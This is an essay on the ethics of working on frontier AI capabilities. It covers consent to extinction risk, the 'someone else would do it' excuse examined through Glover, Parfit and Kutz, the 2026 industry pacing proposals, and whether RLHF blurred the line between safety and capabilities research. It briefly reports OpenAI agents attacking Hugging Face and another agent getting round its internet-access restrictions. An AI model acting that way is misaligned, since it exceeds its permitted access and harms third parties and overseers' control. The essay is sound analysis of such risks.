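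Häggström concedes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, does not work for projects that affect the whole world. If each person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people. According to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, consent without a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom and Dario Amodei, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

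No institution could hold such a vote, and if one did, the majority would still be risking the minority's lives. A harder objection is that people dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a delay. The answer depends on whether failing to rescue people is as bad as endangering them, and most people think it is not. A chemist who leaves cancer research for a job at a paint company has not killed anyone, but one who tests a new compound on strangers without telling them has done something terrible, even if the compound might cure them. A strict utilitarian rejects this distinction and judges the choice by the expected number of lives saved or lost.

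Decker and Häggström also disagree about what people would say if asked. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects most people to find the suggestion crazy. He cites polls suggesting that a majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, but supporting a slowdown is different from refusing a much longer life at a stated risk. Neither has a poll on that exact trade, though a company could commission one.

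### The risks people impose every day

Decker also argues that a strict rule against endangering others would be hypocritical, because we might run somebody over when we drive to work or give someone the flu when we talk to them. He says that risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong in itself, and that critics who argue about how large a risk is too large have accepted that only consequences matter.

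The first half of this is right, and Häggström concedes it too with his example of crossing the street, but the second half does not follow. A person can believe that everyone has a right not to face serious danger from others and still need numbers to decide what counts as serious. Drink-driving laws, for example, set a numerical limit on blood alcohol, and a driver over the limit cannot escape blame by showing that the trip was very useful.

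The usual reply to Decker is that AI differs from driving in scale, in irreversibility and in the absence of any public decision. Scale matters most when the probability is tiny. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, each person faces a risk most of us would ignore, so the objection depends on adding up that risk across eight billion people. For anyone who believes the chance is 10%, the number of people hardly matters, because nobody may impose a one-in-ten risk of death on even one stranger for the sake of a useful product. An engineer who adds only slightly to the total risk can still reply that their own part is small.

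Every road death is irreversible, as are the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom wants to prevent, so irreversibility does less to set extinction apart than our ability to learn from mistakes. After car crashes, societies add seat belts and lower speed limits, and the next year fewer people die. After extinction nobody is left to correct the mistake, so a decision that risks it has to be much better than those we make about traffic.

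The best of the three replies, it seems to me, is that the public never decided to accept this risk. Drivers endanger one another under rules that legislatures made and can change. They carry insurance, and courts can make them pay for the harm they cause. Most people also benefit from accepting the risk, since they travel by road themselves. People who never use AI would still die if it killed everyone, and no court could compensate them. But a vote cannot make every risk acceptable. If 60% of people agreed to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, the other 40% would still have a serious complaint.

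One commenter on Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* objected to calling the situation unacceptable by "normal standards of risk management", arguing that there is no normal standard when the future of humanity is at stake. That may be true, but it does not help the companies, because it leaves them no familiar standard they can claim to have met.

### What admitting the risk adds

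In ordinary moral thinking, as in law, someone who knowingly takes a serious, unjustified risk is reckless. People generally judge recklessness more harshly than negligence, which is failing to recognize a risk one should have known about. If AI caused a catastrophe, a researcher who had put the chance at 10% could not say that it came as a surprise.

Two engineers who do the same work add equally to the risk, even if only one of them thinks it dangerous. The belief affects how much we should blame them, but knowingly taking a risk is reckless only if taking it is unjustified, which is why a surgeon who foresees that the patient may die is not reckless for operating.

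An admission also lets outsiders compare what people say with what they do. Häggström argues that company leaders cannot plead ignorance, because they have spoken about the danger so often. A developer can race towards superintelligence and still consistently say that nobody should. In the comments on his post, Soares gave an example of speaking frankly about AI, in which a developer says that nobody should be allowed to race, but that he is trying to build superintelligence anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next person. Similarly, a country can keep nuclear weapons and sincerely call for mutual disarmament. A better test is what the developer does to bring about a general halt. One who asks for rules in public and lobbies against them in private does not have this defence.

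Admitting the risk is also honest, and people need to know about a danger before they can consent to it, object to it or vote on it. Häggström condemns Anthropic's head, Amodei, for his drive to build ever more capable AI, but calls his openness about the risks commendable. These judgements are compatible because a developer can be honest about a risk and still go ahead without getting permission from the people it affects.

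Blaming only those who admit the risk discourages honesty about it. Suppose two companies build equally dangerous models. The head of one publishes a 20% estimate of catastrophe, while the head of the other privately believes the same and says nothing. If critics condemn only the first, executives will learn to keep quiet. They may also stop funding research that could give them bad news, and the public will know less about the danger.

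The blogger awestover used to criticise Anthropic because, by his account, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of human extinction at about 25% and was building superintelligence anyway. That overstates what Amodei said. Awestover now calls it a mistake to have been so critical of Anthropic in particular. He thinks people who insist on doing capabilities work should do it there, partly because the company has a safety team and a better safety culture.

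Critics can avoid the problem by treating an admission only as evidence of what someone believes. The silent executive in the example is just as reckless as the outspoken one, and has also misled people. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger is too small to matter is not reckless, but may be negligent if they reached that view without looking into it properly. How hard they should look depends on how much harm they could do. A researcher at a frontier company who has never seriously considered the arguments about extinction has a much weaker excuse than a shopkeeper who hasn't. So the third premise, which limits the argument to people who accept the danger, identifies the clearest cases of wrongdoing, but other people may still be at fault.

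### A 25% chance of a horrible mistake

In an online discussion, a researcher at Anthropic said that they work on capabilities because they believe it reduces existential risk overall, but put the chance that this is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. That figure is their estimate of the chance that their own work does more harm than good, not the chance of extinction. They also thought that working on capabilities at other AI companies was probably quite bad.

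Whether the work is a good bet depends on the size of the possible harm and benefit as well as the 25% probability. If the work would lower the risk of extinction in the other 75% of cases, it does more good than harm on average only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case. The researcher did not compare the two, though "immensely harmful" suggests that the harm would be large. But someone who believed that the balance was favourable would not, by their own estimate, be adding to the overall danger. The taxi driver has no such defence, because he knows that jumping is more dangerous than waiting.

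The researcher was objecting to people who call AI company employees evil. The researcher argued that most of these employees do not think their work causes the harm critics fear, so taking the job does not usually violate their principles. A critic replied that people who are sincerely mistaken are still responsible for what they contribute to. The critic argued that someone who works hard to elect a politician they believe is principled bears some responsibility if that politician causes thousands of deaths, and should help to repair the damage, as should someone who works for a company that turns out to be a scam. The researcher agreed that it is reasonable to accuse many people at AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, but thought that most people in their position would have the same failing. The critic answered that most people never put themselves in that position,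 and that those who seek this much power over others have to make sure they use it well.

I think the critic is right about responsibility, although the examples don't fit this case perfectly. The campaigner did not expect the politician to turn out badly, whereas the researcher already thought there was a one-in-four chance that the work was a terrible mistake. The campaigner can also help repair the damage afterwards, which nobody could do if AI killed everyone. A capabilities researcher therefore has to meet that responsibility beforehand, by checking the reasoning behind the 75% and asking people who disagree to attack it. Much of that reasoning concerns what other companies would do if Anthropic stopped, and a person whose job depends on the answer is badly placed to check it alone.

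## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

When a capabilities researcher leaves a frontier AI company, the company usually hires someone else, and if the whole company stopped, its rivals would carry on. Many people in the industry give this as a reason to stay. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, The Next Web called these people's situation a trap. They think the risk is real, but also that stopping alone would leave the frontier to whoever worries least about the risk. If they are right, one person's refusal delays nothing, and the first premise of the case against capabilities work is false for that person.

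### Another employee, another company or another country

"Someone else will do it" can mean that another employee would fill the post, that another company would build the system, or that another country would. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a company may be able to replace an engineer easily even if no other company could build its system.

The claim about employees is the easiest to accept. A commentary on NDTV predicted that staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced", and a company that pays well can fill most posts. But if the replacement comes from a rival AI company, the industry is still one researcher short until someone fills her old post. If she comes from a bank, the industry loses only some time and experience.

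There is also some evidence that companies find it hard to replace the people they most want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They would have little reason to care if the next candidate were just as good. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, though, and the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name the practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

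Whether another company would build the system depends on how many could. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. If so, a decision by either one not to build it matters a great deal, since only the other could take over straight away.

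People who say another country would do the work usually mean China. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about his plans. If the rival is that far behind, stopping would still delay the system by several months. The delay could be longer, because followers learn from leaders. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Those measures make sense only if rivals gain from the leader's progress, in which case rivals would slow down somewhat if the leader did.

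### The arithmetic of replaceability

The act from the previous section kills 8,000 people on average, because it adds a one-in-a-million risk that everyone dies. Suppose that if one engineer refuses to do it, there is a 95% chance that somebody else will do it instead. Refusing then saves 5% of 8,000, or 400 lives, on average. Replaceability has reduced the harm the engineer can prevent by a factor of 20, but 400 deaths would still be a terrible thing to accept for the sake of a career.

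The result changes quickly if the replacement would do the job differently. The table shows how many lives a refusal saves on average. A negative number means that refusing leads to more deaths.

| Harm the replacement would do | Replacement 95% likely | Replacement 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less | 1,160 | 4,400 |
| the same | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% more | −360 | 3,600 |
| 50% more | −3,400 | 2,000 |

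When a replacement is almost certain, an engineer who is only about 5% less harmful than the next candidate does more good by taking the job than by refusing it. This is the best version of the excuse that someone else would do the work, but it's easy to abuse, because most people think they are more careful than their colleagues and nobody can measure a 5% difference in how much two engineers add to the risk of extinction.

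Suppose that 100 engineers each do one such act. Each knows that if they alone refused, there is a 95% chance that one of the other 99 would do the work instead. By this reasoning, each is responsible for 400 deaths, or 40,000 across the group. But together their acts cause 800,000 deaths, which is 760,000 more than the individual figures add up to. If all 100 refused and nobody outside the group could do the work, none of those people would die.

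The engineers' figure of 400 is correct if one person refuses and nobody else changes their mind. But the 95% depends on how willing the other 99 are to do the work, and each engineer is one of those 99 for everybody else. They cannot all treat that willingness as a fact they play no part in.

### Beans, votes and chemical weapons

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could often say the same. Most of us would not take that defence seriously, but he thought anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it surprisingly hard to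 refute.

He first dealt with a different excuse, that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes an English wording in which the bandits go home "pleased to have done no harm".

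Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each small contribution as a fraction of the total instead of as nothing. This "principle of divisibility" does not apply to an extra vote in an election with a clear winner, because winning is not a matter of degree. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, records a student's objection that a fraction of the harm may still be too small to be wrong, as when each person in Los Angeles pollutes the air only slightly. This objection is weaker for AI, where the total harm could be enormous. If the whole field added a 1% chance that everyone dies, or 80 million expected deaths, a six-thousandth of that would be about 13,000 expected deaths.

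The principle of divisibility does not, however, answer the weapons scientist's argument. If a hungry 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home, one bandit's refusal saves no beans. A common response is to ask what would happen if everybody acted like that. Glover rejected this response because a fair description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job, and with that fact included, the conclusion is still that refusing makes no difference.

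He thought it more promising to look at the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do more useful research instead, whereas the other candidates probably would not have chosen their work for its usefulness. If the scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he turns it down on principle, he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work slowly so that the weapons come out worse, he has to deceive his employer every day, which may affect how honest he is elsewhere.

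Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. Refusals could work the same way among the 100 engineers. Suppose each of the 99 others has a 3% chance of stepping in when somebody refuses, which gives about a 95% chance that at least one does. If so many engineers leave that only 20 possible replacements remain, that chance falls to about 46%, and the next refusal saves more than 4,300 lives instead of 400. Glover acknowledged that nobody can say in advance whether a spiral will start. He also accepted that side effects do not always outweigh other considerations, so an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be justified in taking the weapons job.

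Glover expected a refusal to carry much weight only if it came from someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Coxon was unknown when he resigned, yet millions of people read his warning, and Alberto thought it helped Amodei's call for a slowdown to be well received a few days later. Asianet Newsable reported soon afterwards that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, had left Google DeepMind and was calling for an end to the "manic race". Very few resignations get this much attention, and Chughtai may have decided to leave before Coxon did. But an employee who judges a refusal only by how quickly the company would fill the post overlooks the influence it can have on other people.

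### Responsibility for what people do together

Glover mostly asks what difference a refusal makes. Other philosophers think a person can act wrongly even when refusing would have made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong, so Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

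This accounts for the 760,000 missing deaths, since the 100 engineers together caused 800,000 deaths and each knowingly took part. It works less well if people outside the group would have built the same system. Parfit's group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If researchers in another country would have built the system just as soon, the 100 engineers could not have prevented the harm, so the group has to include those researchers too. The engineers might still be acting wrongly as part of the larger group, but it's harder to see what any of them should do, because they can't make an agreement with people they will never meet.

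Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally took part in it, regardless of the difference they made. He does not require that the group could have prevented the harm. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a real difference. On this view, the excuse that someone else would do the work fails for the pretraining researcher, who intends to help the company build a more powerful model. But the crews over Dresden were trying to destroy a city, while AI researchers would be trying to avoid a catastrophe, even if they had foreseen it.

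In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributed, what the person knew, and whether they shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A person can be complicit even if the wrong would have succeeded without their contribution. Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity can be justified overall, and they discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where aid workers fed people who needed food but also helped the killers who controlled the camps. On this account, an engineer who is easy to replace may be less to blame than one who is essential, and may even be right to stay, but is still responsible for contributing.

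On all these accounts, people can be complicit only in something wrong. If a company is right to build frontier AI, its engineers aren't complicit in wrongdoing by helping to build it, however much they contribute. So the engineer's defence depends partly on the company's, which is usually that somebody worse would build the technology instead.

### A more careful company

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He says a careful company can put pressure on its competitors to match it by showing that safeguards work, publishing its methods and attracting the best staff. He calls this a "race to the top" and does not describe the plan as getting to safe AI before others reach unsafe AI. He claims that overall risk can be lower with such a company than without it.

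Suppose a careful company's model would cause 8,000 expected deaths and a careless rival's would cause 12,000. If the careful company takes the rival's place in the market, there are 4,000 fewer expected deaths, but if both launch, the total is 20,000. The careful company therefore has to keep its rival from launching more than two times out of three to make things better on average. Frontier companies haven't displaced each other like this so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models.

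The argument looks better if a careful company makes its rivals safer without replacing them. If four careless rivals' models together cause 48,000 deaths, the company would only have to make each rival a sixth less dangerous to make up for the 8,000 deaths its own models cause. This is a serious argument, and Amodei relies on it. But the company also has to make up for any acceleration it causes. Amodei concedes that a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi replies that Anthropic is inducing others to join two races, one towards good practice and another towards superintelligence. He considers the safety standard at the top of the first race far too low to make this worthwhile. He also points to Amodei's remark that a company can have this kind of influence, though less of it, without being in the lead.

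It also matters who the careless rival is. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later OpenAI, writes that he expects the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch on the grounds that someone else would do it otherwise. But the most likely candidates, he writes, were "also researchers nominally motivated by alignment", and they were using the same justification. He also argues that Amodei's earlier work on scaling up OpenAI's models helped create the race that Anthropic now offers to make safer.

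Ngo is partly reconstructing other people's motives from memory, and he is angry with many of them. One of his examples also supports the excuse that someone else would do the work. He praises Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but this didn't keep such a product off the market for long, because OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Some companies without safety-minded founders would presumably have built one eventually as well.

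Still, if Ngo is partly right, these groups were more like the 100 engineers than like a careful company facing a reckless rival. They knew one another, had worked together and worried about the same danger, so they were better placed than almost any other competitors to agree to hold back. Ngo advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others, partly because others copy them and partly because people who reason alike tend to reach the same decision. This advice suits researchers whose rivals are former colleagues, though it would be poor advice for someone whose only rival was certain to go ahead regardless.

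### When the rival drops out

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. In an interview quoted in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he saw that his fear was groundless as soon as he reached Los Alamos in early 1944, because even the Americans, with their industry intact, were still far from a bomb despite an enormous effort. That March, according to the Nuclear Museum, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in the year it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat left before Christmas. A summary of his recollections at Digital Commonwealth says that the American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss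 his reasons.

Joseph Rotblat's colleagues completed the bomb without him and tested it about seven months later, so it was true that others would do the work if he left. It was no longer true that Germany would build a bomb first, yet hardly anyone else left. Richard Feynman, who also worked at Los Alamos, told the BBC decades later that when Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider.

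Secrecy made it harder for the scientists to reconsider. David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, told Makhijani in an interview that the scientists had no idea officials had discussed Germany as a target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943. The scientists also had other reasons to continue by then, above all the war with Japan, but many of them had joined for different reasons.

Many capabilities researchers could find themselves in Feynman's position. Ngo suggests that people state which beliefs their decision depends on, so that others can hold them accountable if those beliefs turn out to be false. Someone who builds AI because of China could write down what evidence would show that China had fallen far behind or was willing to stop, and what they would do then. AI researchers can see much more of their rivals' work than the physicists could, because companies sell their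 models and outsiders test them. So far, that evidence shows the rivals are still racing.

A rival may also continue after the other side has stopped. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. An expert interviewed for PBS's *Plague War* said that the Soviet Union knew it was far behind at the time and apparently then decided to prepare for production, building large facilities for anthrax and other agents. This supports the argument that another country would go ahead. The expert still called the American decision wise, because the United States did not need the weapons and could not have asked others to stop while it kept its own. The example offers little reassurance to a government that believes it needs advanced AI for its defence.

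### Did the companies try to end the race?

Anyone who says "I would rather nobody built this, but someone will" should want a way to stop everyone from building it. If they oppose one that becomes available, the fact that someone else would build it was not their real reason. A promise to stop if everybody else does requires no action while the others continue, so what the companies did in 2026 is more useful evidence.

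In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One could defend the change as honest, since a pause by a company in third place might achieve little and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is worthless. But rivals can match an unconditional promise, whereas if every company says it will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one will pause. Anthropic would also have to judge for itself whether its lead was large enough.

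Employees then asked for a way to slow down together in the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing it did not commit anyone to quit or stop work, but it was what one would expect from people who sincerely believe they cannot stop alone.

In September, Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic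 committed itself only to giving evaluators that access.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", according to Asianet Newsable. Elon Musk also backed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right about research, withholding those abilities would not slow the race inside the companies.

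The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were less welcoming. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese objection has some basis in the essay. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead", and he wanted to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves that lead.

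Karpf (2026) made a similar point about companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but did not think the industry should regulate itself. Being ahead also weakens Anthropic's own excuse, because a company with a lead can give up some of it for safety without waiting for an agreement.

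OpenAI showed that a company can stop some of its work on its own, at least for a while. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got round its restrictions on internet access. NDTV reports that OpenAI's head of policy now says safety should take priority when it conflicts with speed. OpenAI took these steps while still competing with other developers and without any agreement. But it was responding to failures in its own systems, which it had good reason to fix anyway, and pausing for weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a place at the frontier.

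### What followed after October

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve future ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. This was meant to give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor.

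Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has accepted a delay a sixth to a quarter as long on its own. That fits what he says about competition, since a company that fears its rivals would accept a longer delay only if they had to accept it too. Anthropic's own delay also shows that fear of rivals does not rule out every unilateral delay.

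Anthropic and OpenAI both continued to release frontier models during the autumn. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it also listed on the stock market. By the end of November, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, before Amodei announced the delay. These releases show that Anthropic's competitors had not all agreed to slow down, but they don't show that Google took advantage of the delay.

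Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Zvi welcomed this, but reported that the companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Some politicians want to end the race. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

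Only the first of those reasons concerns what somebody else would do. Zvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered every relevant party, including China. If he would, he can consistently defend Anthropic's work as a response to the race, and his only objection to a halt is that it may not be feasible. If he would not, Anthropic would want to keep building even if nobody else did, and its defence depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that the company can make it safe.

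## Can safety research be kept apart from capabilities research?

Many people at frontier companies do safety research because they fear the technology, yet some of their results have made AI much more useful and drawn more money into building it. People in the field call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality. The best-known example is RLHF, which safety researchers developed as a step towards alignment and companies now use to turn language models into products. If such side effects are large and hard to avoid, someone can join a safety team and still speed up the technology they fear.

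### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF trains a model on those preferences.

Engineers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning. They ask people to write good answers to a range of requests and train the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to each new request, and human raters say which they prefer. The engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal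 scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The engineers also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its original version. The reward model predicts the raters' judgments imperfectly, so training too hard on its scores produces answers that score well but that people dislike.

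RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of, including errors they miss. Christiano, Irving and others therefore treated it as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which would build a more capable system from many models that imitate people, in the hope that the whole would be as safe as its parts.

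### From toy environments to ChatGPT

The early experiments were far from any product. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's preferences to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI then applied the method to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT in 2022. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done little differently in those papers. Ngo points out that Christiano's theory relied on the safety of imitating people, but OpenAI added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

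The papers did teach safety researchers something. According to a commenter on Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and rarely praises work at AI companies, was happy with one about summarising text. Its researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and they measured how far they could push it before that happened.

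WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, had a weaker justification. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on it in 2021, the year Ngo joined the company. Ngo remembers him saying roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved at the time that this was obviously not a good reason.

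ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Ngo believes it inherited much of WebGPT's code along with ideas from InstructGPT, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, and OpenAI dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier product and brought many billions of dollars into AI.

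### How much RLHF contributed

In a retrospective defending his work on RLHF, Christiano says he thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good dialogues. If he is right, the chatbot boom would have happened without RLHF, so RLHF's side effect was small. Ngo finds this very suspect and refers readers to objections by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Ngo also complains that the first version of the retrospective did not mention ChatGPT.

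His main evidence is OpenAI's report that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which would count directly against Christiano. But OpenAI's sentence compares the small model with ordinary GPT-3. The chart Ngo cites does include a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI compared all the others with it.

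The correction matters because ordinary GPT-3 had neither imitated good answers nor learned from human feedback. The comparison shows that raters valued the two steps together more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much each step contributed. In the InstructGPT paper, raters also preferred models that had imitated good answers to ordinary GPT-3, and liked models further trained on human feedback better still, so the feedback did add something. Ngo also passes on a caution from Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, that the small model's win probably overstates how good it is, since OpenAI had trained it to please such raters.

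Ngo's second piece of evidence is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023. He says it had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". One chatbot is weak evidence, especially since Sydney's underlying model and instructions also differed from ChatGPT's. If Ngo is right about how Microsoft trained it, Sydney also supports Christiano's position, because a large company was willing to launch a chatbot without RLHF.

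Demis Hassabis said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", a remark Ngo takes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis was comparing RLHF with raw networks, which again leaves out the supervised alternative. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better and probably made the public want them sooner. It doesn't show that chatbots would have failed without RLHF, and nobody has a good estimate of how much later public demand would have come.

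### Ngo's case against the distinction

*What just happened?* argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and RLHF is one of its several examples. Ngo explains in a comment how this could happen without anyone abandoning alignment outright. Christiano's early theory directly addressed the hard parts of the problem. His RLHF work at OpenAI was meant to help people do such research later, and Amodei's work on scaling up language models was meant to help research like Christiano's by giving it better models. Each justification sounds reasonable given the one before, but the last one makes training the world's largest language model a contribution to alignment.

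Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI and that Irving supported it. But safety researchers did not create the GPT models alone. GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, neither of whom came to it through alignment.

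DeepMind was slower to take language models seriously because its senior scientists expected AGI to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds. According to Mallaby, Irving's arrival from OpenAI was decisive in changing this. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began Gopher, the company's first large language model, and Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title describes it as alignment research, but Ngo considers the work important for Gemini, Google's later product.

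Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, remembers colleagues arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning, though he doesn't remember who said it first. He doubts they were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. This inference is weak, since someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns its goals from scratch in a simulated world and worry much less about using feedback to adjust a model that already imitates people.

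In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic built one in order to align it, and described this as tackling alignment "directly". This assistant was the predecessor of Claude. Anthropic later replaced some of the human feedback with feedback from AI systems, and then used models to write tests and look for flaws in other models. Ngo thinks the more principled methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never arrived.

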